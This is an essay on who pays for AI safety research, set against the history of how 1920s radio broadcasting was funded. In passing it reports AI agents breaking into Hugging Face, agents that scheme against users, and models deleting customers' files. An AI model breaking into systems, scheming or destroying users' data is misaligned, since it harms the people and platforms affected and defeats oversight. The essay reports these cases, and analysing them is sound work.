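In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) worked out who would have to give something up if a developer did more safety research. In the model, a developer at what Gan calls full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, which produces stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The main scenario, adapted from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, begins with an AI that can automate coding and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top human experts. The danger is that humans permanently lose control of AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces this danger from then on.

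Capability, F, increases at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, and K is total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is how much faster research goes when the researchers have a more capable model to help them. In the main scenario ε is ½, so halving x slows progress to 71% of its previous speed.

Now suppose the developer doubles the safety share from 5% to 10%. It can take the five percentage points from either of the other uses:

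| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers' share** | falls from 45% to 40% | stays at 45% |
| **Capability research's share** | stays at 50% | falls from 50% to 45% |
| **Immediate cost** | customers lose about 6% of their services | progress is about 5% slower |
| **End of the 18 months** | on time | about 18 days late |

These costs follow from the equation above and from Gan's assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute used to provide them. The delay is short because total compute is growing so quickly that the developer soon makes up most of the lost work.

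The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. Gan finds that taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if customers would hold more than 63.5% of all compute afterwards. Below that share, they have less to gain from the research finishing, and taking compute from the research does less harm. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to any use, which suggests that customers could get most of the freed chips. But it also warns investors that it might be left with equipment that doesn't suit its needs.

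The answer also depends on how much of a developer's compute goes to capability research, because cutting a large share by a few percentage points causes little delay. If that share is above about 64%, capability research is the cheaper source of compute for safety work, even if customers could use every chip it frees. According to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If those accounts are typical, developers could do more safety research most cheaply by slowing capability research a little.

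Gan also finds that a developer should do more of the customer-funded safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. In the main calculation, customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one percentage point more. All these probabilities start from judgments about risk that other researchers would dispute, so the comparisons between policies are more useful than the probabilities themselves.

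### When would a developer do this unprompted?

In Gan's model, a regulator decides. For a self-interested developer, the extra research is worth paying for if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the company's value, is more than 2.1 months of sales. This assumes that a catastrophe would destroy the company's whole value and that the lost services come entirely out of its sales.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with the extra safety research | How much the company must be worth |
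|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | about 9 months of sales |
| 25% | 14% | about 19 months of sales |
| 1% | about 0.5% | about 35 years of sales |

The last row assumes that the research removes the same proportion of the danger, roughly half, when the danger is small.

Investors value the leading AI developers at many times their yearly sales, well above the 19 months in the second row. A developer that believed either of the first two rows would therefore have ample selfish reason to pay, and if it didn't, free riding would be a poor explanation. A developer that believed the last row probably wouldn't pay. But the public might gladly give up two months of AI services to remove a half-percentage-point chance of losing control for good, because it stands to lose far more than the value of one company's shares.

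Competition weakens the private case. If five similar developers each added a fifth of the danger, and the other four ignored the first one's findings, the first would remove only about a fifth as much risk for the same money. The sums in the last column would be roughly five times as large. A developer might also fear losing customers to a rival while it used its chips for research. Gan represents rivals only by a deadline that lets no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late.

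So a company's private stake seems to be enough to motivate safety work that customers notice, such as preventing a model from deleting their files, and protection against a disaster that the company expects and believes it could prevent. It is not enough for work on dangers that the company thinks unlikely or that would mostly hurt other people, or for tools that are as useful to its rivals as to itself.

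### Pooled funds and gifts in kind

AI developers have also tried sharing the cost. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. That October, they set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million.

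The AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to find ways to make advanced models less dangerous and to run standardised tests on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced the first grants in April 2024. They were for research on models that developers had already released, so the money could not go to studying a dangerous model before its release. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 more recipients, who had received over $5 million between them. They included Apollo Research, which was building tools to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which was testing whether agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

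More than 100 applicants competed for those 11 grants. Some rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but this suggests that a shortage of money, as well as of talent, was a constraint. The fund has since reserved its remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. After adjusting for inflation, its total since 2023 is only about twice what one radio company spent in 1922.

The fund avoids one weakness of the manufacturers' levy. A company that sold cheap radios could undercut members by refusing to pay, whereas a few million dollars makes no difference to the price of an AI model. But because the contributions are so small, the fund's survival is little evidence that the same companies would share a cost of several hundred million dollars. The fund also lacks a formula like the levy's, which would have made each manufacturer's payment rise with its sales.

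AI developers who fund safety work together could also face the suspicion that RCA did. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to launch an AI safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. It could pay for tests that no single developer would fund, but it could also write standards that favor its founders. RCA's critics similarly expected a few large manufacturers to run the shared stations for their own benefit.

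Suppliers have a different interest from developers. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia pledged $250 million over five years to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reported that the pledge is for access to compute rather than cash, and that Nvidia had not signed any contracts when it announced the pledge. Its cloud partners in Britain will provide the compute on Nvidia chips. Most of it should go to the wider British safety community, with a portion for researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The work will use Nvidia's own software for running agents securely.

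Nvidia resembles the set maker in the radio example that had all the sales. It sells chips to many competing developers, so it gains from public confidence in AI whichever of them wins the most customers. That gives it a better reason than most to support research that everybody can use. But it also has a reason to support research that needs many chips, and may be less interested in methods that don't.

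A gift of compute is worth less to researchers than the same sum in money, since they can't pay salaries with it. It may also cost the donor less than its stated value, particularly if some of the chips would otherwise have been idle. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside safety researchers a smaller gift of the same kind, up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the developer's service for training models. The grants are for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the company had recently released two such models. Like a set maker's concert, the research should make the donor's product more attractive.

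### Asking listeners for money

Listeners could also have paid for programmes voluntarily. In September 1919, before regular broadcasting began, the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback suggested transmitting operas by radio and asking listeners to contribute in advance. He calculated that the scheme could pay for itself if one listener in ten took part, and he expected it to be in use across the country very soon. White calls the scheme completely unworkable.

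In the $60,000 example, if only one household in ten pays, each payer must give $6, three times the $2 that the programmes are worth to an average household. The plan therefore needs people who value the programmes unusually highly or enjoy giving.

Two attempts in the 1920s to fund radio through voluntary payments did not attract enough payers. In 1922 the National Co-Operative Radio Society proposed to collect fees from members, pay performers and broadcast from a network of powerful stations, but the plan made little progress. In 1924 a committee of wealthy New Yorkers asked listeners to the station WEAF to send money for leading musicians, but received too little to pay for the planned series. WEAF's listeners could already hear music without paying, and sponsors supported some of the station's programmes, so listeners had little reason to fear losing the broadcasts if they sent nothing.

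The first lasting success came much later. KPFA in Berkeley, California, began broadcasting without advertising in April 1949. Its founder, Lewis Hill, estimated that it could survive if 2% of the potential audience paid $10 a year. It ran out of money in 1950 and closed for about nine months, then returned with help from supporters and later from a Ford Foundation fund. KPFA is still broadcasting, so voluntary payment can support a station for decades, but KPFA needed more than its listeners' payments to survive its first few years.

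American public radio has since made such appeals routine. A common estimate is that about one listener in ten gives, the proportion Gernsback hoped for, but reaching them has taken more work than he expected. Stations now hold regular fund drives, donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and businesses and grants pay for much of the rest.

Economists have used these stations to test the theory of free riding. In *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution* (2009), Jen Shang and Rachel Croson worked with a station during a fund drive. When listeners called to give, the person answering told some of them how much another member had contributed before asking for a pledge. In the most effective version, the average gift was about $13, or 12%, higher than among callers who heard no figure. The effect was clear among new members but not among people renewing. Someone who cared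 only about keeping the station going would have given less after hearing of a large gift, because the station needed the money less. These callers seem to have taken the figure as a sign of what people normally give.

However, all of them had already decided to give, so the experiment is much better evidence on how to get more from donors than on how to persuade the nine in ten listeners who don't give.

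A related worry is that a government grant to a station replaces gifts. If listeners cared only about the station's total budget, an extra dollar from the government could reduce their giving by almost as much. In a 1989 paper on contributions to public radio, Bruce Kingma estimated that it reduced their giving by only about 13.5 cents, leaving the station with about 86.5 cents of new money. That is an average for one kind of charity, with thousands of small donors who probably didn't follow the station's other income closely. A few large companies deciding whether to fund a test suite would follow its other funding much more closely.

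### What an outside donor can change

In the earlier example, a test suite costs 10, is worth 4 to each of five developers and needs at least three of them to share the cost. A donor's money could help here or be wasted. If three developers would have agreed to share the cost anyway, a donor who pays the full 10 saves them money but produces nothing new.

If the developers can't agree, the donor doesn't need to pay for everything. A gift of 7 leaves 3 unpaid, and a single developer would gain 1 by paying it, which makes the five what Olson called a privileged group. Each developer may still wait for one of the others to pay. A donor can reduce that risk by offering the money for a limited time or by asking each developer for a small part of the remaining 3.

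The people who would benefit from AI safety work are unlikely to support it the way listeners support KPFA. Listeners hear the programmes every day and notice if they stop, but people who were never harmed by an AI system don't know which research, if any, protected them. The donors are therefore mostly a small number of rich individuals and foundations that have studied the subject.

### A few large donors

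The largest of these donors can outspend the developers' joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, on its own. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supports many safety organisations. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant. That is more than three times the $10 million that the AI Safety Fund started with.

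Redwood's work also shows why outside money can be useful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to investigate. A developer can hire investigators after an accident, but someone must already have paid for their training and earlier research. Coefficient Giving had paid for Redwood's without knowing which developer would need its help.

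Epoch AI's *Funders* gives a more detailed picture of one organisation. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and produces FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. It lists all gifts of $70,000 or more, and those from Coefficient Giving have grown quickly:

| Date | Gifts from Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | $4.1 million |
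| 2025 | $8.6 million |
| 2026 (to October) | $26.1 million |

Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI total about $47.8 million. Other donors gave about $2.2 million in gifts for which Epoch AI states an amount, so Coefficient Giving provided roughly 96% of the combined total. A radio station with 10,000 subscribers loses little when one of them cancels, but Epoch AI would probably have to shrink a great deal if Coefficient Giving stopped giving, so it has reason to care about that funder's opinion. Epoch AI also earns money from developers and other clients, and aims to charge them at least as much as commercial consultants would, so that donations don't subsidise companies.

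Much more money may be coming. Stan reported a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that new AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and Anthropic had done so by late November 2026. The $40 billion covers all giving, including to hospitals and universities. If 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, or about 40 times everything the AI Safety Fund has raised.

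This funding would indirectly resemble the set makers', since the money for checking AI companies would come from those companies' success. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Chen, who works on funding for AI safety, asked several people in the field about the danger. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) considers a fall of about 80% in the leading developers' value or revenue within two years. One respondent thought the chance was "not that low" and mentioned that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated it at 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI, in which case the older donors would lose money at the same time as the new ones.

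One reply to Chen was that this might not matter, because funding could be worth much less if AI stalled. That seems right if prices fell because AI had stopped improving. But prices could also fall because cheap competitors had taken the leading companies' profits, or because a serious accident had frightened their customers. There would then be at least as much safety work to do, and less money to pay for it. Evaluators could protect themselves by keeping reserves in assets unconnected with AI. Epoch AI has investments, but some are in semiconductor and AI stocks.

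## Restricting the service to those who pay

Set makers and donors paid for programmes that anyone could hear, and either could stop at any time. A station that could cut off people who didn't pay would have a steadier income, because each listener would have a reason to keep paying. Between 1893 and 1924, several companies and one government tried to make broadcasting a club good, available only to subscribers.

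### Programmes down a wire

The Telefon Hírmondó, Budapest's telephone newspaper, had 6,200 subscribers by 1901, according to *The Telephone Newspaper* (World's Work, 1901). The American consul-general reported in *Budapest News-Telephone* (Nash, 1909) that a year's subscription cost $7.31 and included two receivers. Subscribers paid quarterly in advance, so the company did not have to collect payment for programmes they had already heard. If all 6,200 paid that price, they brought in about $45,000 a year. The company also sold short commercials and textbooks for its language lessons.

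In 1893 the London Echo predicted a "doubtful future" for the telephone newspaper, because subscribers would need a telephone. The service was still in business sixteen years later, but few other cities copied it. White notes that wired systems were expensive to build and run, and covered only small areas. A telephone newspaper needed another line for each household it added, whereas a radio station could reach another household at no extra cost.

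George Squier of the US Army Signal Corps found a way to avoid most of that expense. Radio waves follow metal wires, so a company could send programmes along the power lines that already ran to people's houses, a method Squier called "wired wireless". In 1923 a subsidiary of the North American Company, which owned electric utilities, began a trial on Staten Island in New York. Radio Broadcast's *Giving the Public a Light-Socket Broadcasting Service* (1923) describes how a transmitter fed the signal into the island's 2,300-volt lines and subscribers plugged a rented receiver into a light socket. The company added the rent, about $2 to $5 a month, to the lighting bill.

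The company counted about 25,000 potential subscribers. If a tenth of them had rented the cheapest receiver, they would have paid a total of $60,000 a year. That matches the cost of the station in the earlier example, but the rent also had to cover the receivers and repairs.

The signal reached every house on the power lines, so the company was in effect charging for the receiver. It transmitted on a wavelength of about 8,000 metres, far outside the range of ordinary radios, but anyone able to build a simple set for that wavelength could probably have listened for free. The trial eventually failed. In 1927 *Wired Radio*, an article in the New Zealand press, still described the service as experimental. Competition may have been a bigger problem than cheating, since anyone on Staten Island who bought an ordinary radio could hear New York's stations without paying a rental fee.

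### A nickel in the slot

In June 1922 Binns proposed charging for radio programmes by having stations distort the sound so that only a receiver with a matching decoder could make it intelligible. Stations would also change wavelength between phrases, so that only an automatic receiver could keep up. Each family would drop a nickel into its receiver for an evening's entertainment, and someone would collect the coins every month. News would stay free, because Binns expected many organisations to be eager to broadcast it at their own expense.

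The price was low enough to be plausible. A station that cost $5,000 a month would need 100,000 nickels, or one paid evening a month from each of the 100,000 households in the earlier example. But Binns gave no figure for the cost of making the receivers or collecting the coins. Every decoder would also have contained the secret of unscrambling the signal, so a competent amateur could have taken one apart and built another without the coin slot. A station that scrambled its concerts would also have had to compete with hundreds that didn't, and nobody tried the idea for radio at the time.

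### Australia's sealed sets

In May 1923, a conference of Australian radio interests agreed on a scheme promoted by Ernest Fisk of Amalgamated Wireless (Australasia), or AWA, a company that made receivers. Each listener would subscribe to one station and buy a receiver that could pick up only that station. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Wireless Telegraphy Regulations* (1923) made the scheme law on 1 August.

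An approved set had to respond to the wavelength stamped on it, and could not respond to any wavelength more than 10% longer or shorter. Wavelength is the speed of light, c, divided by frequency, so the tuning formula given earlier becomes:

λ = 2πc√(LC)

A set for a station on 1,000 metres could tune only between 900 and 1,100 metres. The maker fixed the coil and capacitor to keep the set within that range, then sealed it. Only the maker, an accredited agent or a government officer could lawfully break the seal.

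Subscribers paid the station three guineas (£3 3s) a year, and the government another 10 shillings for a licence. Those who wanted a second station had to buy another receiver or have the first one altered, and pay both subscriptions. The regulations also offered a cheap licence to people who wanted to experiment with radio reception. The possibilities looked like this, if both stations charged three guineas:

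| Listener | Yearly cost, apart from the set | Stations the set could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber to one station | £3 13s | One |
| Subscriber to two stations | £7 6s | Two |
| Licensed experimenter | 10s | Any in range, but lawfully only for experiments |
| Unlicensed home builder | Nothing | Any in range, at the risk of losing the set |

The government had foreseen that people would build their own sets, and home builders were supposed to put the tuning parts in a box and pay an official 2s 6d to test and seal it. Dealers could sell receivers or complete tuning units only to people with licences, and had to keep records that the stations' employees could inspect. But a builder who bought some wire and wound a coil at home left no such record. Halving the number of turns on a coil of the same size cuts its inductance to about a quarter, which halves the wavelength the set receives.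 An aerial on the roof might show that a household had a radio, but not how many stations it could receive.

Only 1,400 listeners took out licences between August 1923 and June 1924, according to VK5PAS's *Broadcast Listener Licences* (2021). Even if all of them paid three guineas, the stations received £4,410, or about £1,100 for each of the four then operating. At the exchange rate of the time, that would have kept Binns's typical American station on the air for about five weeks.

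Home-built sets defeated the scheme partly because they let people listen without paying. The National Film and Sound Archive's *Radio and TV licences* says that the subscriptions could not last once people built sets that received several stations. The historian Griffen-Foley writes in *New Waves* that enthusiasts also found ways to convert sealed sets.

But a home-built set was also a better radio. Museums Victoria, which owns one of AWA's sealed sets, explains that these sets were expensive, that people also wanted to hear the many amateur broadcasters, and that building a set was more satisfying. By March 1924 two Sydney stations had been broadcasting daily for months, but the trade paper Wireless Weekly (1924) complained that "the public will not buy" the sealed receivers. The seal had made the lawful product worse than the unlawful one, so even listeners willing to pay for programmes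 had a reason to avoid the sealed set.

The Australian government gave up this restriction in July 1924. Its *Wireless Telegraphy Regulations* (1924), dated 17 July, took effect at once. The Daily Telegraph's *Australia and Wireless* (1924) reported that listeners could now use open sets, which received any station, and that there would be two classes of station. A compulsory licence fee for all listeners would fund Class A stations, while Class B stations would support themselves, mainly by advertising.

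The number of licences rose from over 1,200 in 1924 to more than 300,000 in 1929, according to Museums Victoria. Better receivers and more stations would have attracted many of these listeners under any system. But people could use an open set without paying at least as easily as a sealed one, so evasion alone can't explain why so few had signed up before.

Scrambling later made it cheap to exclude viewers who didn't pay. By 1983, Americans had over 30 million pay-cable subscriptions, according to Henry's *The Economics of Pay TV Media*.

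### Should a station exclude people if it can?

A household that values the programmes at 50 cents doesn't subscribe at a price of $1, although serving it would cost the station nothing. This waste concerned Samuelson in his debate with Minasian, who cared more about how a station learns which programmes to make.

Minasian thought Samuelson's reasoning would also imply that a second television channel was wasteful, because everyone could watch the first at no extra cost. A second channel is useful because viewers want different programmes, but the cost of serving one more viewer doesn't show which programmes they want.

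Samuelson recognised in 1958 that choosing among an almost infinite number of possible products is "a terrible social computation problem" (quoted in Hammond). Making programmes free and paying for them from taxes would let everyone watch, but someone would still have to choose which programmes to produce.

Suppose 100,000 households can receive a station that can afford either a concert series or a variety show, which cost the same.

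| | Concert series | Variety show |
|---|---|---|
| What it is worth to each household | $1.20 to 60,000 households, 50 cents to the other 40,000 | 40 cents to all 100,000 |
| Listeners if it is free | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total value if it is free | $92,000 | $40,000 |
| Takings at a price of $1 | $60,000 | Nothing |

If the concerts and the variety show are both free, they attract the same audience, so counting listeners gives the station no reason to prefer the concerts. Prices reveal the difference in value, since the variety show would earn only $40,000 even at its best price of 40 cents. But charging $1 for the concerts shuts out the 40,000 households that value them at 50 cents, which loses $20,000 of value and leaves $72,000.

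A free station does better than that if its managers choose the concerts, and worse if they choose the variety show. On average, free programmes are worth more if the managers choose correctly more than about 62% of the time. The station should therefore charge if its managers are guessing at random, but not if they have a reliable survey.

Charging for programmes can also lead a station to choose the less valuable one. Suppose one programme is worth $1 to each of 30,000 households and 40 cents to each of the other 70,000, a total of $58,000. Because the station must charge everyone the same price, it can collect at most $40,000, by charging 40 cents. A second programme worth $1 to each of 45,000 households and nothing to the rest would bring in $45,000, so the station would choose it even though its total value is lower.

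Minasian's strongest evidence came from advertiser-funded television, the alternative that American viewers actually had. The networks were dropping programmes with 15 to 25 million viewers because they needed about 30 million to make a profit. At 10 cents a viewer, such a programme would have earned $1.5 million to $2.5 million. Nobody knew how many viewers would have paid, but free television gave them no way to do so. Minasian objected in *Television Pricing and the Theory of Public Goods* (1964) that public goods theory rejected subscriptions for falling short of an ideal, when it should have compared them with the other available systems.

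In principle, viewers could choose programmes by paying for them, and the station could then let everybody watch. Minasian found this attractive but expected it to fail, because people would learn they could watch without paying and would stop revealing what they wanted. He thought paid and free television could coexist.

### Members, clients and subscribers in AI safety

AI developers already share some information only with each other. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models by distillation. This exchange protects the companies' commercial interests, but developers could share incident reports in the same way.

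A members-only rule can solve the free-rider problem for incident reports without raising any money. Suppose each of five developers could write a report that does it 2 units of harm, through legal risk and embarrassment, and gives each of the other four 1 unit of benefit. If the reports are public, a developer gains 4 units from reading the others' reports whether or not it writes one, so it does better by withholding its own. If only contributors can read the reports, a developer that withholds its own avoids 2 units of harm but loses 4 units of benefit. All five then have a reason to contribute, so the rule excludes none of them.

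Limiting the reports to those who contribute excludes universities, regulators and new companies that have nothing to report. Some of them might gain more from the reports than the members do, and sending them a copy would cost almost nothing. The members could admit them as readers without weakening the rule, as long as no developer could use this exception to avoid contributing. The main risk is a leak, since a report describing how someone got past a model's safeguards would also help attackers.

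A developer is also more likely to pay for an evaluation of its own model if the results are confidential, because it can keep a bad one to itself. But if the test finds a flaw that four other models share, their developers must each pay to find it again or go without the finding. If each test costs 10, the five developers would spend 50 to find a flaw that one shared test could have revealed for 10. A developer could also publish only its good results, which would mislead customers about its record.

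A time limit would preserve much of the incentive and reduce the waste. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and an evaluator's contract could set a similar delay. The client would have time to fix the problem, and other developers would learn of it soon afterwards. Some developers would still refuse to commission tests on those terms.

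Paid access to testing tools is the closest counterpart to a radio subscription. Suppose a tool costs $1 million a year to maintain and five developers each pay $200,000 for it. Another 200 university groups would value it at $2,000 each. None of them would buy it at the full price, so $400,000 of benefit would be lost. The supplier could give them free access without losing any revenue, because it can easily distinguish a university from a large company. A radio station could not so easily tell which households valued its concerts at only 50 cents. But if the supplier also runs the tests on its own computers, each new user adds to its costs, which is a good reason to charge for that part of the service.

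The sealed sets suggest another limit on what a supplier can charge. Developers have engineers who can build their own tools, and many good tools are already free. A paid tool that restricts its users, for example by supporting only one company's models, may lose even those who are willing to pay.

### Test questions that have to stay secret

Some secrecy is needed to protect the good itself. One check is whether the owner would still withhold something after a donor had paid its whole cost. The supplier of a testing tool could then give it to everyone, but an evaluator would still have to hide the test questions to keep them out of models' training data.

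Suppose a model can work out half the answers on a test but has also memorised 30% of them. It gets the memorised 30% right and half of the remaining 70%, so it scores 65%. The extra 15 points are the kind of systematic bias that Esposito and Zhang include in their model of benchmark decay. Samuelson's argument for letting everybody in doesn't apply here, because one more reader of the questions may cost nothing to serve but could ruin the test for everyone else.

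Evaluators struggle to hide questions from the developer whose model they are testing, because they usually have to send the questions to a model running on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. According to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, this was why OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and not the fully hidden one. They add that a developer that knows an evaluator's scoring method can build its model to satisfy it, and that questions about subjects such as cyberattacks may be dangerous to release.

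Developers also have secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, which arises when each side needs information that the other wants to withhold. For example, an evaluator may want to see how a model's safeguards work, but the developer may fear that a leak would help attackers get around them. The developer may also fear helping competitors, since better safeguards let a company release a model in more situations. Both reasons can be genuine, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the secrecy protects the public rather than sales.

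The main cases compare as follows:

| What the owner withholds | Does withholding it help to pay for the work? | Would releasing it damage the good? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, from non-members | Yes, because members contribute reports | Only where attackers could use them |
| Test results, from everyone but the client | Yes, because more clients commission tests | Sometimes, until the client repairs the flaw |
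| A testing tool, from non-subscribers | Yes, through subscriptions | Usually not |
| Test questions, from developers | Not by itself | Yes |

A test with hidden questions still needs a funder, because anyone can use the published scores for free. Hiding the questions also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good. Evaluators can reduce that problem by publishing a sample and by releasing old questions when they replace them.

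### When exclusion hurts the people who paid

A station that cut off a household lost only the chance of a future subscription, but a developer that withholds a safety method from a competitor may put itself in danger.

Suppose four developers have paid for a method that makes serious accidents less likely, and a fifth refuses to pay its share, which is 2. An accident caused by the fifth would cost each of the others 20 in lost customers and stricter regulation, and the method would cut the chance of one from 10% to 4%. Withholding the method to put pressure on the fifth would therefore cost each payer 1.2 on average (6% of 20), or 4.8 for all four, which is more than the 2 they are owed.

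The fifth developer can work this out too, and may refuse to pay because it expects the others to give it the method anyway. On these figures they should, and they might even benefit from paying part of the fifth developer's costs of using the method, since developers sometimes ignore free safety methods.

The payers do have one good reason to withhold the method. If they give it away, other developers may refuse to pay for the next one, and the group could lose more in future contributions than the 4.8 it saves now. This reason is stronger when the group expects to fund many methods, and weaker when the danger is immediate or the accident could be irreversible.

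Whether the payers gain by withholding a safety method also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. If a competitor's model deletes its customers' files, those customers may switch to a more careful developer, and the payers benefit from having kept the method to themselves. Their threat to withhold it is then as believable as a radio station's. The threat is least believable for methods that prevent disasters affecting the whole industry or the public, which most need shared funding. The payers would do better to release those methods and withhold something whose absence hurts only the non-payer, such as help with installation.

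## Advertising and other ways to sell something alongside the free good

American radio began to pay for itself when stations gave up on charging listeners and instead charged the businesses that wanted to address them. Stations couldn't stop a household from hearing a concert, so they left the concert free and sold a few minutes of the audience's attention alongside it. They could charge for those minutes because they could refuse airtime to a soap maker that didn't pay.

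Lescarboura (1922), in *With an Eye to the Future*, described this arrangement before it was common. Lescarboura expected that once manufacturers stopped paying for programmes, department stores, magazine editors and election candidates would pay tolls for occasional talks, and that these tolls would fund the concerts and the news.

A few stations had already tried something similar. From 1912, some mentioned a local shop on the air in return for records to play. In 1920 an amateur in Jersey City reportedly leased his station to a newspaper, charging $35 for twice-weekly broadcasts.

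### Toll broadcasting

In February 1922 AT&T announced a national network of stations that would sell airtime to anyone who wanted to address the audience. The company called this toll broadcasting, after the charge for a long-distance telephone call. AT&T would provide the station, as it provided a telephone line, and the customer would provide the talk. AT&T also believed that its patents gave it a near-monopoly on American broadcasting.

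AT&T's first station, WBAY in New York, went on the air on 25 July. Technical problems forced the company to move to another of its stations, WEAF, in mid-August, and it had still sold no airtime. On 28 August the Queensboro Corporation paid for a 15-minute talk promoting Hawthorne Court, an apartment complex.

Many accounts call this the first radio commercial, but White lists several earlier ones. WGI, near Boston, had hired a salesman to sell 30 hours a week at $1 a minute, and on 4 April it carried a programme for the Packard Motor Company of Boston. If WGI had sold all 30 hours, it would have earned about $7,800 a month, well above the $5,000 cost of the station in the earlier example. But WGI stopped selling time almost immediately, after either a government inspector or AT&T intervened.

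WEAF's sales remained slow because plenty of other New York stations would carry the same programmes for nothing, and a station can't earn much by charging for airtime that its neighbours give away. AT&T was also so afraid of causing offence that it turned some customers down. WAAM in Newark quietly took their cash, while its managers worried that the government might close the station.

AT&T then tried to enforce its patents. By the end of 1922 it was claiming that all but 41 of the country's more than 500 stations infringed them. It offered the stations licences in early 1923, but few accepted, and in early 1924 it sued WHN in New York. WHN settled, then falsely complained that its new licence forbade advertising, which caused an outcry about monopoly. AT&T had set out to be almost the only seller of airtime, but its licences let every station that settled sell airtime too, and use AT&T's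 telephone lines to broadcast from outside its studio.

For a while the main exceptions were General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, because AT&T used an older patent-sharing agreement to stop them from selling airtime. That is why their 1925 committee was looking for another source of money.

### Networks and national sponsors

Toll broadcasting began to earn significant sums when AT&T linked stations by telephone line. If an orchestra costs $600 for an evening, a single station reaching 100,000 households must recover 0.6 cents per household. Six such stations sharing the orchestra need only 0.1 cents per household, plus line rental. Networks also suited companies that sold the same battery or washing powder everywhere. *The Eveready Hour*, which began weekly network broadcasts on 6 October 1924, greatly increased advertisers' interest.

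Early sponsors said little about their products. The Gold Dust Corporation paid for a programme of banjo music and songs by the "Gold Dust Twins", and the grocery chain A&P paid for the "A&P Gypsies". People in the trade called this indirect advertising, because the announcer named the sponsor but did not try to sell anything.

Revenue grew quickly, though the figures are patchy. In early 1924 Hoover estimated that American broadcasting cost $5 million a year and said that stations earned no direct revenue from it, overlooking the few that sold airtime. Smulyan cites a report that NBC sold $11 million of airtime in 1929 and still made no profit, partly because it paid AT&T so much for lines. In 1931 NBC made a profit of about $2.3 million, and its rival CBS slightly more. Dempsey's *The American System*, a study of Hoover's part in these events, gives a figure of $100 million for all radio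 advertising in 1930. That looks high next to NBC's 1929 sales and may include more than airtime.

### Hoover's warnings and the limits of 1922

Many people in radio hated the idea of advertising. Hugo Gernsback, who had hoped to pay for opera with voluntary contributions, wrote in 1923 that no broadcasting at all would be better than broadcasting that depended on advertising. Emmanuel Celler, a New York congressman, introduced a bill to control radio advertising and mocked it with an imaginary station owned by the Jumbo Peanut Company. Even the advertising trade was hostile. The magazine Printer's Ink warned that listeners who resented a sales talk in their own homes might turn against advertisers in general. Its readers also had reason to fear that radio would compete for their clients' money.

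Hoover was the most prominent critic of radio advertising. At the first national radio conference in 1922, he said it was inconceivable that the country should let radio be "drowned in advertising chatter". At the third, in October 1924, he warned that there would be no radio left if a speech by the President became "the meat in the sandwich of two patent medicine advertisements".

The 1922 conference recommended that toll stations be the least important of four classes of station and have a restricted range, and that sponsored programmes mention only the station's call letters and the sponsor's name. If the government had adopted these rules, WEAF could not have broadcast the Hawthorne Court talk.

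But Hoover's department did not have the power to impose them. His assistant told a newspaper that no federal authority could suppress advertising, because the department could act only on interference between stations. Congress could have changed this, but the bills that followed the first two conferences failed. The second conference's 1923 report did not mention toll broadcasting.

Hoover might have fought for the power to ban advertising if he had wanted it. According to Dempsey, he disliked government control of programmes even more than he disliked advertising, and regarded a ban as censorship. He also opposed fees on listeners, partly because he thought the government could not collect them. He came to accept indirect advertising. In 1925 the fourth conference condemned direct selling but left the matter to station owners.

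Listeners may have minded advertising less than Hoover expected. In 1925 the Atwater Kent company sent a questionnaire to 5,000 of them, and 80% replied. Only about one in four respondents thought there was too much advertising. However, Atwater Kent was not neutral, since it made radios and sponsored programmes, and the respondents had heard mostly the mild advertising of the time.

### Was advertising inevitable?

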